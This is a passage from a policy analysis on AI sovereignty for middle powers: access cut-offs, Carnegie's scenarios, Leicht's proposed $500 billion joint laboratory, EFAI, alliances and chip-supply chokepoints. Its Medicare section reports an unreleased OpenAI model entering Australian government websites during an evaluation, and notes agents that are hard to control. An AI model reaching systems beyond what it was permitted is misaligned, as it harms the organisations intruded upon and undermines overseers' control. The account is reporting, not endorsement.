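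The next cut-off could last longer. In June American businesses lost access along with everyone else, which gave the administration a strong reason to settle the matter quickly. If AI companies learn to verify nationality, a future order could shut out only foreigners, leaving less domestic pressure to lift it. Companies also restrict access on their own initiative. Anthropic still offers Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it has vetted.

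### The Medicare breach

On 18 June, while Australians were locked out of Fable 5, an unreleased OpenAI model got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The model was searching for answers during an OpenAI evaluation. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), it obtained non-public statistics, but OpenAI says the model saw no personal health records.

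OpenAI learnt of the breach in August, while reviewing its training incidents after the attack on Hugging Face. On 10 September, 12 weeks after the breach, it sent an email to a publicly listed address. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, told the public about the breach later that month.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew to Sydney to apologise to a parliamentary committee on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites. Kwon said the Medicare breach was "not super-sophisticated" and agreed that it might never have been discovered without an email. He also said the company had wanted to understand the facts before it told anyone. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving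 its agents.

According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon said OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers because staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical people to tell. He said OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training and had reported another breach to the New South Wales government within 48 hours. Anthropic told the committee it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar Australian case.

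The data were of little interest and the intrusion did little harm. But the Australian government had no part in the test, did not notice the intrusion, and learned of it only from the intruder's owner. An Australian frontier model would not have changed any of this, though better website security might have. Kwon advised Australian organisations to spend more on that security.

Australia is also considering a law that would make companies report such incidents, and OpenAI says it would welcome one. The law could have shortened the wait between August and 10 September, but not the first six weeks or more, when OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. A useful law would therefore also have to require companies to monitor their agents. Australia can reasonably expect OpenAI to obey, because the company wants to do business there. A country where OpenAI has few customers would find it harder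 to enforce the same law.

### Carnegie's four worlds

Leicht's case for joining the race is that if the best AI gives its owners decisive economic and military power, and no ally can rely on the United States for access, then a country needs its own frontier model, whatever it costs. He thinks the logic is sound and both premises are open to dispute, though he sees growing evidence for them. The cut-off in June supports the second premise, but it does not show how much a country loses by using a slightly older or cheaper model.

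This loss depends on the gap between the best AI systems and open or other cheap alternatives. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026), written by three staff members of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, calls this gap the frontier premium. The paper combines the premium with the speed of progress at the frontier to describe four possible worlds.

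Chokepoint World is a scenario of fast progress with a large premium. Large amounts of compute bring dramatic gains, the leading companies learn to prevent distillation and protect their research, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. The gap between American and Chinese models then grows quickly. Washington has the motive and the means to restrict the best systems, and allies lobby for limited access, mainly for their government agencies.

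The names of the other three suggest where they belong. The last column of the table is inferred from the two variables, except in Chokepoint World, where it follows Carnegie's advice.

| World | Speed of progress | Frontier premium | What would suit a smaller state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Control something the United States needs |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Negotiate long-term access to the best models |
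| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Put cheap models to work quickly and prepare for disruption |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Adopt AI patiently and specialise |

In Adopt for Advantage, a government with $2 billion to spend could train civil servants, connect hospital records and help small firms use AI, and a mistake would set it back a year or two. Building a national frontier model would be a waste, because something nearly as good would be cheap or free. In Transform or Die, the government should spend on much the same things, but faster, because competitors in other countries are using the same cheap models. Criminals are using them too, so some of the money should go to defending networks, and some should go to helping people who lose their jobs.

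In Tiered Access, the best models are worth paying for, and the supplier decides which countries get which models. Slow progress makes a long contract attractive, since the model a country secures this year will still be good in three years. In Chokepoint World, a contract may not survive the next security scare. The $2 billion might do more good in a factory making a component that American chip companies cannot easily replace, because Washington would then be more reluctant to cut the country off.

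Such a factory takes years to build, and a country has the least time in Chokepoint World. Winter-Levy and his co-authors recognize this and urge governments to act before they can tell which world is coming, because they think a position in the supply chain is valuable in almost all of them. They cite two encouraging examples, Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s and China's investment in electric vehicles in the 2010s, but they chose these because they succeeded. A fair test would also count the governments whose investments failed.

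### Which world is this?

AI progress looks fast. By Anthropic's own figures, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test of the kind of projects freelancers do, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1. The AI Security Institute's tests of cyberattacks also showed rapid improvement. It is less clear whether this will continue. Segal notes in *The AI Balance of Power* that many leaders of frontier laboratories expect more compute to keep producing better models, which could bring superintelligence within three to five years, but that other researchers are sceptical.

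The frontier premium is harder to judge because it varies with the task. For the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, it was apparently zero, since Kimi K2.7 found them too. For serious cybersecurity work, it is probably large. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled humans. But on 2 June the company predicted that many other developers would have models in the same class within 6 to 12 months.

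The faster capability grows, the more a given lag matters. To stay within a factor of 1.5 of the leader's capability, a follower can be seven months behind if capability doubles once a year, but only about ten weeks behind if it doubles every four months. Open models are a few months behind the best models. That lag would hardly matter if progress were slow, but it could give the best models a large advantage if progress were fast. Transform or Die is therefore possible only if followers speed up along with the leaders, or if the leaders' extra capability makes little difference to most users.

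Using an older model may well make little difference to many users. A tax office that wants to answer letters and spot errors can probably manage with last spring's model, but a team defending a power grid wants a model as good as the best one its attackers could have. The same country can therefore be in Transform or Die when it reforms its ministries and in something close to Chokepoint World when it defends its networks, so a single national AI strategy with one budget and one big project would suit it badly.

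A large premium also does not guarantee that Washington will hoard its best models. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes between AI that mainly gives military power and AI that mainly promotes growth. A government can keep the first kind to itself and still benefit from it, but the second is valuable only when businesses use it, ideally including allies' businesses. The June orders and requests fit this distinction because they concerned hacking, although they also cut off people who wanted the models for ordinary work.

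### Countries with a place in the supply chain, and those without

The Netherlands and Taiwan have companies that the AI industry cannot do without. If Washington permanently cut either country off from frontier AI, it would put its own supply of chips at risk. Uruguay has no such company, so Washington would lose almost nothing by cutting it off. In Chokepoint World, having such a company could matter more than wealth.

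Leverage made no difference in June. The order applied to every foreign national, so Dutch engineers lost Fable 5 at the same moment as Uruguayan ones. Leicht concludes that economic interdependence does not really bind an administration that acts so quickly and with so little thought for the consequences abroad. He may be generalising too much from 18 days. A supplier of chip machinery cannot reverse an order over a weekend, but it could make the order very expensive over a year. Leverage protects better against a lasting cut-off than against a sudden one, so even countries that have it need a fallback for the first few weeks.

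States without a supply-chain position also differ from one another. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* notes that middle powers, unlike the least developed countries, at least have working economies and bureaucracies that AI could transform. Chile, with its universities and functioning ministries, could do very well in either Adopt for Advantage or Transform or Die. A very poor state with unreliable electricity might gain little from even an excellent free model.

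The greatest risk for smaller states may be coming to depend on foreign AI without noticing. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) describes a hypothetical Latin American country that uses a foreign company's AI to run its power grid, ports or soy exports. The systems save money and reduce emissions. Then a diplomatic quarrel or a corporate dispute interrupts the updates, and ships wait in the harbour. The country never tried to join the AI race and could not have afforded a frontier model, but it could have insisted before signing the contract that the port be able to run for a month without the supplier.

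## Should a smaller state build its own frontier AI, alone or with others?

Strictly, "sovereign AI" means AI models, data and computing that a state controls and can keep running if foreign suppliers withdraw. A port that can run for a month without its foreign supplier already has a little of this. Many people use the term more loosely. For example, *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Chatham House, 2026) recommends four "sovereign AI" strategies, one of which is to align with an AI superpower.

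### Three aims under one name

A government that wants sovereign AI may be trying to match the world's best models, keep a usable model a few months behind them, or own the data centres that run someone else's model.

| Aim | Protects against | Leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Match the frontier | Losing access to the best models | Supply of foreign chips, and the cost of staying at the frontier |
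| Stay a few months behind | Sudden cut-offs, and sending secrets to a foreign company | Defence against attackers with better models |
| Own the data centres | Shortages of computing, and data leaving the country | Access to any model whose owner can withdraw it |

Owning data centres is a popular aim in Europe. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) reported one such plan in July. Stanciuc's *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* (2026) reports that in September a group including the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager proposed that Europe have 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030. The EU had about 5% in 2025. If the world's capacity grew fourfold by 2030, Europe's would have to grow twelvefold to reach that target.

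A state can get much of the protection of building its own model behind the frontier without training one, by running a downloaded open-weight model in its own data centre, as long as companies somewhere keep publishing good ones. Suppose Portugal had owned a large data centre in June 2026 and used it to run Fable 5 under licence. Portuguese medical records would have stayed in Portugal, but Washington could still have ordered Anthropic to withdraw the model. Nobody abroad could have switched off an open-weight model that Portugal had downloaded and was running there instead.

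Smaller states may not be able to keep relying on open models. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) expect security agencies to press companies not to publish models that someone could turn into weapons. They add that even open models can come with restrictions, such as the ban on most military uses in the licence for Meta's Llama. The proposal calls on countries outside the United States and China to build frontier AI together, and Bengio and Hatz are among its 29 signatories.

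### The $500 billion project

The most detailed plan for matching the frontier is Leicht's *The Moonshot*, published during the cut-off of June 2026. Leicht doubts that anyone will carry it out, and invited people to read it either as a plan or as proof that the idea is hopeless.

He told 80,000 Hours that his ideal members are the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and Japan, with Taiwan if possible. But he expects Britain, South Korea and Japan to rely on their own relations with Washington, at least at first. That leaves the EU, Canada and Australia as the likely core. Europe would bring most of the money and industry, Canada would add researchers, and both Canada and Australia could host data centres. Other countries could pay for guaranteed access without a full vote.

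A company organised like today's frontier laboratories would do the work. Each government would appoint a "czar" to deal with the company. Leicht hopes this would keep ministries out of technical decisions. His estimates for four years add up as follows.

| Item | Cost in $ billion |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, in data centres | 275–300 |
| Keeping voters on side, for example with cheaper electricity | 80 |
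| Staff | 65 |
| Rented computing and existing public supercomputers | 25 |
| Buying up existing AI companies | 25 |
| Energy and power grids | 13 |
| American coding agents for the first 18 months | 3 |
| Total | 486–511 |

Leicht warns that his computing figures may be far off, though he is fairly confident of the order of magnitude. The chips would draw five to six gigawatts, about the output of five or six large nuclear reactors.

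The staff budget covers seven founders, about 150 senior researchers and 3,000 technical employees. It allows $40 billion over four years for the technical employees, or $3.3 million each per year, because the project couldn't offer shares that might make them rich. The $10 billion for senior researchers looks too high, though this hardly affects the total. Leicht puts their pay at $5 million to $8 million a year, which for 150 people over four years would be $3 billion to $4.8 billion.

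Most of the recruits would have to come from American laboratories, because they would bring unpublished techniques. Leicht calls this a somewhat legal form of industrial espionage and expects it to get harder as the laboratories tell each employee less. Abecassis and colleagues are optimistic about recruitment because, by their count, 87 of the 100 most cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But that count includes people who grew up elsewhere, have long been settled in the United States, and may not want to leave.

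The project would begin on rented chips. Leicht expects it to produce a rudimentary model, a few months behind the frontier, within months of the first data centres opening. If all went well, a frontier model would follow about two years after the launch.

### Could the members afford it?

The project would cost about $125 billion a year. According to Tom's Hardware, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, almost six times as much. The think tank Brookings concludes that no coalition of middle powers could come close to matching American spending. But the four companies need much of their capacity to serve billions of customers, while the project could spend its early years on research. Leicht makes a fairer comparison, between the project and the planned computing of one large American laboratory.

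The members could afford the project. The EU, Canada and Australia have a combined annual income of roughly $25 trillion, and the project would cost about 0.5% of that each year. If members paid in proportion to income, Canada would pay $11 billion or $12 billion a year. Adding Britain, Japan and South Korea would lower the share of income needed to about 0.35%. By comparison, the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of American national income in its most expensive year.

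Governments may still refuse to pay. The United States paid for the Manhattan Project during a world war, but Canada's finance minister would have to borrow for a product with no obvious customers. Leicht thinks probably no treasury would happily buy its share.

Abecassis and colleagues give much lower cost estimates for frontier AI than Leicht does. They project that the leading training run of 2028 will cost $6.6 billion and the leading computing cluster $20.6 billion. Buying a leading cluster every year from 2025 to 2028 would cost about $40 billion, roughly a seventh of Leicht's estimate for chips and data centres. The estimates differ mainly because Leicht also counts the computing for experiments, further training and the project's own coding agents. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that their figures are not annual budgets and that leading laboratories may do several such projects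 a year.

They also believe that good ideas can replace some of the spending, and point out that DeepSeek and Mistral got fairly close to the frontier for less money. Leicht answers that the famously low cost figures for Chinese models cover only the final training run. He is probably right about the accounting, and a government that budgeted only for that run would soon need more money.

### What could stop it?

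The project was meant to make its members independent of the United States, but it would still rely on American technology. Nvidia is American, so Washington could block its chip exports. The project would also need American coding agents until it had its own, and Anthropic already limits how its most advanced models can be used to develop frontier language models.

Leicht's answer is a "coercion shield". If Washington blocked the chip shipments, the members would withhold ASML's machines, raw materials and, if Japan and South Korea had joined, memory chips. Nvidia would suffer at once and lobby the American government to back down. He also hopes that Washington would expect the project to fail, as earlier European efforts have, and so wouldn't try to stop it until the chips had arrived.

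In a reply titled *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj is sceptical about this leverage. ASML's monopoly has gained the Netherlands almost no influence over American export controls, because the United States can retaliate in defence, finance and trade. The blogger suggests forming the same coalition but using it first to bargain for access to American models. The members would save $500 billion if that worked, and could still build the laboratory together if it didn't.

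However, Leicht estimates that every six months of delay would add at least $100 billion to the cost, because chips are getting scarcer, American coding agents harder to access and American retaliation harder to avoid. On that estimate, a year of bargaining would raise the cost to $700 billion. Bargaining would be worth trying only if it had a better than 29% chance of making the project unnecessary, assuming that access is as good as ownership. That seems a reasonable bet, but anyone who doesn't trust Washington to keep an agreement will disagree.

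Both versions of the coalition could collapse if key members left. The United States might offer Britain large data centres and an exemption from export controls, and Leicht doubts that Britain would refuse. Suppose the project could survive losing small members, but not Germany, France, the Netherlands, Canada or Australia. If each of these five had a 90% chance of staying for four years, independently of the others, the chance that all five would stay is only 59%. Leicht would therefore make members hand over most of their money and other resources at the start, with no way to get them back. This would discourage members from leaving, but also make joining harder to defend in parliament.

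The project may also come too late. If it started in early 2027 and kept to Leicht's timetable, it would have a frontier model in early 2029, after American laboratories had spent two more years using AI to improve AI. He adds that reaching the frontier "helps for about three months", after which the project would need enough customers or subsidies to stay there.

Abecassis and colleagues reply that an unsuccessful attempt would still leave its members with data centres, skilled people and useful datasets. Leicht thinks a project that falls short isn't worth pursuing as a response to an American lockout. He has a point, since a useful dataset would do little to reassure a country that fears conquest by superior AI. But the members could still rent out the data centres or run open models in them, although the chips would lose much of their value within a few years.

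Another laboratory in the race could also make a catastrophe more likely. In the worked game, half a percentage point of extra risk cancelled the benefit of a 2% chance of winning. Abecassis and colleagues say their partnership would make safety one of its main goals and attract researchers who are uneasy about the companies. It would also face less pressure from investors. But a laboratory would have strong reasons to hurry if it was two years behind, had spent hundreds of billions in public money and existed because its members feared being left behind. Leicht also wants it to copy American laboratories' methods for building AI, so it would probably have the same trouble controlling its agents.

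### Why not stay a few months behind?

Leicht thinks that building a follower, a model that trails the frontier, is a compromise that solves the wrong problem. If Washington withholds the best models and they are decisive, a model six months behind won't protect anyone. Followers would also find it harder to keep up, because they couldn't distil a model they had no access to. If Washington doesn't withhold the best models, a country can simply buy them.

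He distinguishes between followers that learn from the frontier and followers that do all their own research and finish four months later. A country whose laboratory did all its own research would pay almost the full price of a frontier laboratory without ever having the best product. Learning from the frontier is much cheaper, but it depends on American companies continuing to offer their best models.

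The argument doesn't cover the case in which access is unreliable. During the June cut-off, a bank or ministry that relied on Fable 5 would have benefited from having its own model, even a slightly worse one. A follower company also lets a defence ministry train on secret data without showing it to a foreign company. Leicht accepts some of these advantages and favours encouraging follower companies through ordinary economic policy. A downloaded model provides most of the same protection, so the case for paying to train a new one depends largely on how likely companies are to stop publishing models for download.

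An open follower might also annoy Washington. Leicht notes that if it stayed four months behind American companies, they would have only four months to sell each new capability before a free version appeared. American agencies would have the same four months to prepare for terrorists getting the capability.

### What changed between February and June

Leicht had given different advice in February 2026. He and Dean Ball argued in *The Race Worth Winning* (Foundation for American Innovation) that middle powers were never going to win the race to build frontier AI and could concentrate on using it well. They warned against "waiting for a sovereign solution that never arrives". Their plan depended on buying frontier models from abroad, and they left open what arrangements could guarantee the supply.

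In June Washington showed how quickly the supply could stop. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that events were moving much faster than he had expected, and that he had thought there would be another year to arrange access deals. But he still wanted American companies to build the models and allies to contribute what they did best. He would support the $500 billion project only if Washington blocked access deals and governments really wanted to build.

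He recorded the interview on 19 June, when Americans had also lost access to Fable 5, and he called the episode a red herring because no country had better access than another. A week later, American organisations began to regain access to Mythos 5 while foreign partners waited. That was much closer to the unequal treatment he feared, though Mythos 5 was a restricted model and not on general sale.

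### Mistral and Apertus

Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, is widely regarded as Europe's best chance of catching up. Fortune (2026) reports that ASML led a $2 billion investment that valued the company at $14 billion. The investment is large for a European start-up, but Leicht's project would spend as much in about six weeks.

Mistral trained its Large 3 model, released in December 2025, on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, a thousandth of the number Leicht wants. On LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the model entered sixth among open-weight models, well behind the best open and closed models of the time. In October 2026 the company announced a new open-weight model that it said could challenge its rivals, according to CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*. Companies usually say this about new models, so independent tests are a better guide.

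Mistral is now trying to get more computing power. At a meeting in December, Mistral and ASML agreed to develop European capacity for frontier models, according to Income Magazine's *Opt giganți industriali europeni s-au angajat la Paris în proiecte*. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said at the same meeting that the United States and China had both restricted access to leading technology over the past year.

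Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released a public model, Apertus, in September 2025, along with its training data and code. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so Apertus took about 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10^24 operations, a sixteenth of the reporting threshold that the American government set in 2023. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, that would take 4.4 million chip-hours and cost around $10 million at $2 to $3 an hour. Salaries, experiments and the supercomputer would be extra.

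In its developers' tests of general language understanding, Apertus did about as well as Llama 3.1, a model of the same size that Meta had published more than a year earlier. More capable free models are available, but Switzerland gained a model whose training data outsiders can inspect and a group of people who know how to train the next one. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2025) praises the coalition behind Apertus for sharing infrastructure instead of negotiating treaties. Apertus is good value at this price, but it gives Switzerland no protection if the best American models become decisive.

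### Could a country attract a frontier company instead?

A government that can't build a frontier laboratory might try to persuade one to move to its country. Britain's experience with DeepMind suggests that the government should look closely at who would own the laboratory. Google bought the London company in 2014 for more than $500 million and now decides what happens to its models, although DeepMind's researchers still work in London. Chatham House now calls the sale a cautionary tale, though many people saw it at the time as a sign of confidence in British AI.

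An American company's office in Toronto or Paris would bring jobs, taxes and experienced engineers, some of whom might later start local companies. But the June order covered foreigners everywhere, so an office abroad would not have kept the models available. Moving the company's headquarters and ownership abroad might keep them available, but Washington would be unlikely to allow the export of the weights.

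Buying a smaller company is easier. Leicht thinks $25 billion would buy the useful half of the AI sector outside the superpowers, including Mistral, Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha. Cohere and Aleph Alpha agreed a deal in April 2026. He values the companies mainly for their staff, since none has come close to building frontier AI.

### A CERN for AI

Supporters of a joint laboratory often cite CERN, the European physics organisation near Geneva. Twelve states founded it in 1954, and its members pay roughly in proportion to their national income for machines that none would build alone. Abecassis and colleagues borrow this way of sharing costs for their frontier partnership. They want a few central sites, rather than one per member, so that good researchers work side by side, and managers who can act without waiting for every government to agree.

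On 2 December 2026, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg announced a similar project, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit laboratory due to start in 2027. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* quotes a Polish deputy minister as saying that the next global breakthroughs in AI must happen in Europe. The members are preparing a public consortium that would pool their computing and own the laboratory, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*.

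The EFAI initiative is small, although the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) calls it historic. Libnanews puts its initial resources at just over €1 billion, including €800 million over five years from private partners, partly in computing time and engineering help. The governments are considering adding 100 million chip-hours a year, the output of about 11,400 chips running continuously. A training run at the American threshold of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours, so the laboratory could do one such run a year and little else.

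EFAI plans to study models of the physical world, new ways of learning and AI for science, rather than try to match the frontier with today's methods. Leicht thinks such research is unlikely to succeed, because an American laboratory with more chips and researchers is more likely to find any better method. But EFAI costs roughly one four-hundredth as much as his project, so it could be worthwhile even if a breakthrough is unlikely. European governments are putting far more money into industrial uses of AI. *Europe's billion-euro offensive* (Krempl, 2026) reports that 19 EU countries plan a programme of more than €10 billion.

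The comparison with CERN is weakest for a laboratory that wants to reach the frontier. CERN publishes its results, and no company competes with it to find new particles. Frontier laboratories keep their best techniques secret, so a joint laboratory would have to do the same or help its rivals catch up. EFAI's founders want both open science and new companies, but Libnanews notes that they haven't yet set the terms for releasing models. CERN's equipment also stays useful for longer. The Large Hadron Collider started 14 years after CERN approved it in 1994, and it is still the most powerful machine of its kind. AI chips bought on such a schedule would be obsolete by the time the laboratory started using them.

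A joint laboratory makes more sense when its members have something AI companies lack. CERN has about a million terabytes of data from its collider, and in October it agreed to work with Mistral on Flare, a model trained on simulated particle collisions. Flare may replace several specialised programs that physicists now use. Neither partner has announced a budget or a date.

Even publicly organised projects rely on American companies. AMD, an American chip maker, is one of EFAI's two named private partners. Nvidia and Google DeepMind are among the first contributors to the European Commission's RAISE scheme, which collects models, computing and data for scientists, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026). A university that can't afford its own chips should probably accept the help, but it should keep copies of the models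 and data it would need if the help stopped.

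## Can a smaller state rely on an ally, on bargaining or on adoption?

Most smaller states will keep buying their best AI from American or Chinese companies, even if they set up their own laboratories. They can try to secure the supply by allying with the country it comes from or controlling something that country needs. They can also use AI in ways that leave them less dependent on any one supplier.

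### A promise of access

Chatham House treats alignment with one superpower as a deliberate strategy. The state commits to American or Chinese AI instead of spending money on a niche of its own or bargaining jointly with other smaller states. In return it expects lower costs, quick access to advanced models and some security. The United Arab Emirates became the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American data-centre programme. It secured large data centres and access to advanced models with a combination of money, energy and location that few countries can offer.

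A state that aligns may have to accept its patron's standards and may lose access to the rival's markets. The patron may also change its mind. Chatham House therefore recommends "informed dependence", with written terms for when the patron may suspend access, enough local experts to evaluate foreign systems, and a way to leave the arrangement.

A guarantee of access to AI resembles a nuclear umbrella, but the two promises are hard to believe for different reasons. An American president who used nuclear weapons to defend Japan might lose American cities. Selling AI to Japan carries no such risk, and American companies profit from it. But officials can suspend access in an afternoon, as they did in June 2026, and call the suspension temporary.

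A smaller state also needs AI every day, whereas it may never need its ally's nuclear umbrella, so an AI supplier can break its promise gradually. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht distinguishes the risks that a supplier might raise its prices, ration its service when computing is scarce, or cut the customer off. A country that can switch suppliers is fairly safe from high prices, and one that draws on data centres in several places is safer from rationing. Countries cannot stockpile AI services as they do oil. To guard against a complete cut-off, Leicht recommends secure national systems for the most sensitive work and a weaker model, perhaps shared among allies, as a fallback.

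An ally's promise of access may also become harder to keep. Leicht points out in *Cut Off* that every answer from a frontier model uses chips that could have served someone else. If demand outruns supply, Washington may want American firms to be served first. Even without a shortage, a foreign AI system may contain limits that its buyer can't inspect. Gupta recalls a similar problem with the Rafale fighter jets that France sold to India while withholding source code.

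### What would make the promise credible?

American troops in South Korea make the nuclear promise more believable, because an invader would probably have to kill some of them. The nearest equivalent for AI is a data centre built under a "compute for access" deal, in which a smaller state offers an American company land and cheap electricity, and the company guarantees access to its best models. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that the terms should be at least as good as those for American commercial customers.

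Suppose a company has spent $10 billion on a data centre in Norway that it expects to use for five years. If it withdraws its models and Norway cuts off the electricity, the company loses about $5.5 million for each day the building stands idle. An 18-day cut-off, like the one in June, would cost it about $100 million, which a large company could easily absorb. A two-year cut-off would cost $4 billion.

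The weakness of this arrangement is that it punishes a company for what may be its government's decision. Leicht expects the company to lobby Washington on its customers' behalf, which should help in a long dispute but might not in the first weeks of a security scare. In *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, the Stimson Center, an American think tank, identifies another drawback for Washington. Countries worried about being cut off may adopt Chinese AI instead, though this effect also builds up slowly.

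The wording of a guarantee also matters. A promise of equal treatment would have been useless when the June cut-off began, because Americans had lost access too. A promise of 90 days' notice would have been more useful, but a company can't give it on behalf of the American government. A smaller state therefore needs an agreement with both the company and the government. Leicht thinks Britain came closest, with its Tech Prosperity Deal with the United States, but the deal has stalled.

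Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) warns that alignment with an ally doesn't guarantee access to the best models in a crisis, and that building data centres does little for a country's cyber defences. Access to a model also doesn't make it safe to use. Uppsala University (2026) considers Claude Mythos 5 critical for Europe to obtain, but notes that the model behaved alarmingly during cyber tests in July.

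### The Vassal's Wager

Hosting a superpower's data centre gives a smaller state leverage only while the superpower cares about losing it. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* considers what happens if AI progresses quickly and governments fail to coordinate. In that scenario, smaller states can neither compete nor make the superpowers stop, so some may try what the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". They back a superpower in the race to superintelligence and hope that it respects their sovereignty after it wins.

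Relying on a patron works only if the patron wins the AI race, keeps control of its AI and avoids a ruinous war with its rival. Even then, the smaller state would have no recourse if the patron mistreated it. South Korea could respond to American troop withdrawals by starting work on a nuclear bomb, but no ally could do anything comparable against a patron with a decisive strategic advantage.

Loyalty to a patron might gain a smaller state little. Suppose, for illustration, that the patron has a 60% chance of finishing first and that, whoever is ahead, there is an 80% chance of avoiding a major war and an 85% chance of keeping control of the AI. The patron then wins safely 41% of the time and its rival 27%.

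A country that stays out of the contest faces the same risks of war and loss of control, so taking sides mainly changes how the winner treats it. If loyalty makes a victorious patron 15 percentage points more likely to respect the country's sovereignty, and a victorious rival 15 points less likely, the overall chance that its sovereignty is respected rises by only 2 points. That is a gain of about 6 points from the patron minus a loss of about 4 from the rival. Taking sides makes more sense for a country that is confident about who will win, or for one such as Taiwan that has much to fear from one side whatever it does.

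### Testing the strongest chokepoint

A smaller state has a better claim on its ally if it controls a chokepoint, a step in the supply chain that has few suppliers and that others can't quickly replace. The best-known chokepoint is ASML's lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. Only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the most advanced chips. It also makes older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, and its only competitor in the most advanced class of these is Japan's Nikon.

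Dylan, a former policy lead at Britain's AI Security Institute, tested how much influence this gave the Netherlands in *Challenges to Chokepoints*. He interviewed former senior American and Dutch officials about their negotiations from 2022 to 2024. Washington wanted the Dutch to restrict sales of DUV machines to China. The Dutch agreed in January 2023 and imposed controls that June. In October Washington extended its own rules to less advanced Dutch machines, and the Dutch later adopted matching limits. These concessions were expensive because China accounted for 70% of ASML's sales of such machines in 2024.

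Dylan's conclusions cast doubt on two apparent signs of Dutch leverage. The United States restricted its own toolmakers first, which one official publicly called a "down payment", but Dylan concludes that it did so because it expected this to hold back Chinese chipmaking. ASML went on shipping machines to China for months after the deal, but Dylan concludes that the two governments had agreed on the timetable in advance. When American officials noticed how many machines ASML was still shipping, the Dutch revoked the licences.

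Washington could have imposed harsher rules from the start. The former officials said it held back mainly because President Biden valued alliances. None of the Americans mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

This is good evidence that owning a chokepoint doesn't automatically bring influence, but weaker evidence about what an open threat would achieve, because the Dutch never made one. They were also arguing about sales to China, which mattered less to them than losing access to advanced AI might. But a president who cares less about alliances would lack the main reason Dylan found for restraint.

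Dylan thinks a supplier has leverage only if the target can't easily replace what it loses, the loss hurts the target more than the supplier, and the supplier can withstand retaliation for long enough. The table applies these tests to the main chokepoints. The times are rough estimates, since nobody has tried any of these measures against the United States.

| What a country could withhold | When it would start to hurt | Time to replace it | Likely American retaliation |
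|---|---|---|---|
| New Dutch lithography machines | A year or more | A decade or more for EUV | Withholding parts and licences |
| Servicing of Dutch machines | Weeks to months | Several years | Withholding parts and licences |
| South Korean memory | Weeks to months | Two to three years | Withholding chipmaking tools, tariffs, pressure over defence |
| Japanese materials | Weeks to months | One year to several | Tariffs, pressure over defence |
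| Japanese chipmaking equipment | Months to a year | Several years | Tariffs, pressure over defence |

### Dutch machines

ASML makes about 70 EUV machines a year. If it stopped delivering them, chip factories could keep using the ones they have, so the supply of chips would grow more slowly but wouldn't immediately fall. Tom's Hardware's *Fire at ASML Could Disrupt EUV Fab Tool Supply* made the same point about an accidental delay, which would have slowed the opening of new production lines.

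Withdrawing service would hurt much sooner. ASML has about 10,000 customer support staff and says that a stopped machine can cost its owner thousands of euros a minute. At €3,000 a minute, a day's stoppage would cost €4.3 million. According to *Increasing Chip Availability Through a New After-Sales Service Supply Concept at ASML* (2022), better planning of service tools and parts reduced very long stoppages by 20%, which saved the industry an estimated €1.5 billion a year. If costs fell in proportion, the remaining very long stoppages would still cost €6 billion a year, even with ASML's help.

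How long a machine would last without that help is uncertain. A short trade-press item, *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China*, suggested that advanced DUV machines in China could stop working the following year. Some would probably fail earlier and others later, because owners would use parts from broken machines to keep others running.

Most of the world's EUV machines are in Taiwan and South Korea. If the Netherlands stopped servicing them, it would also be hurting two other smaller states before any American data centre ran short of chips.

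Nobody could replace ASML quickly. Companies were working on EUV in the 1990s and took about two decades to get it into mass production. Bond University's *Why Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future* reports that Chinese alternatives are still years behind. The United States would have a head start, since an ASML subsidiary in San Diego makes the EUV light source, but it would need mirrors that only the German company Zeiss can make. Washington could retaliate by withholding the light sources, leaving neither country able to make a complete machine. Dylan calls this mutually assured destruction "at best", because Washington could also retaliate in finance or security.

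### South Korean memory

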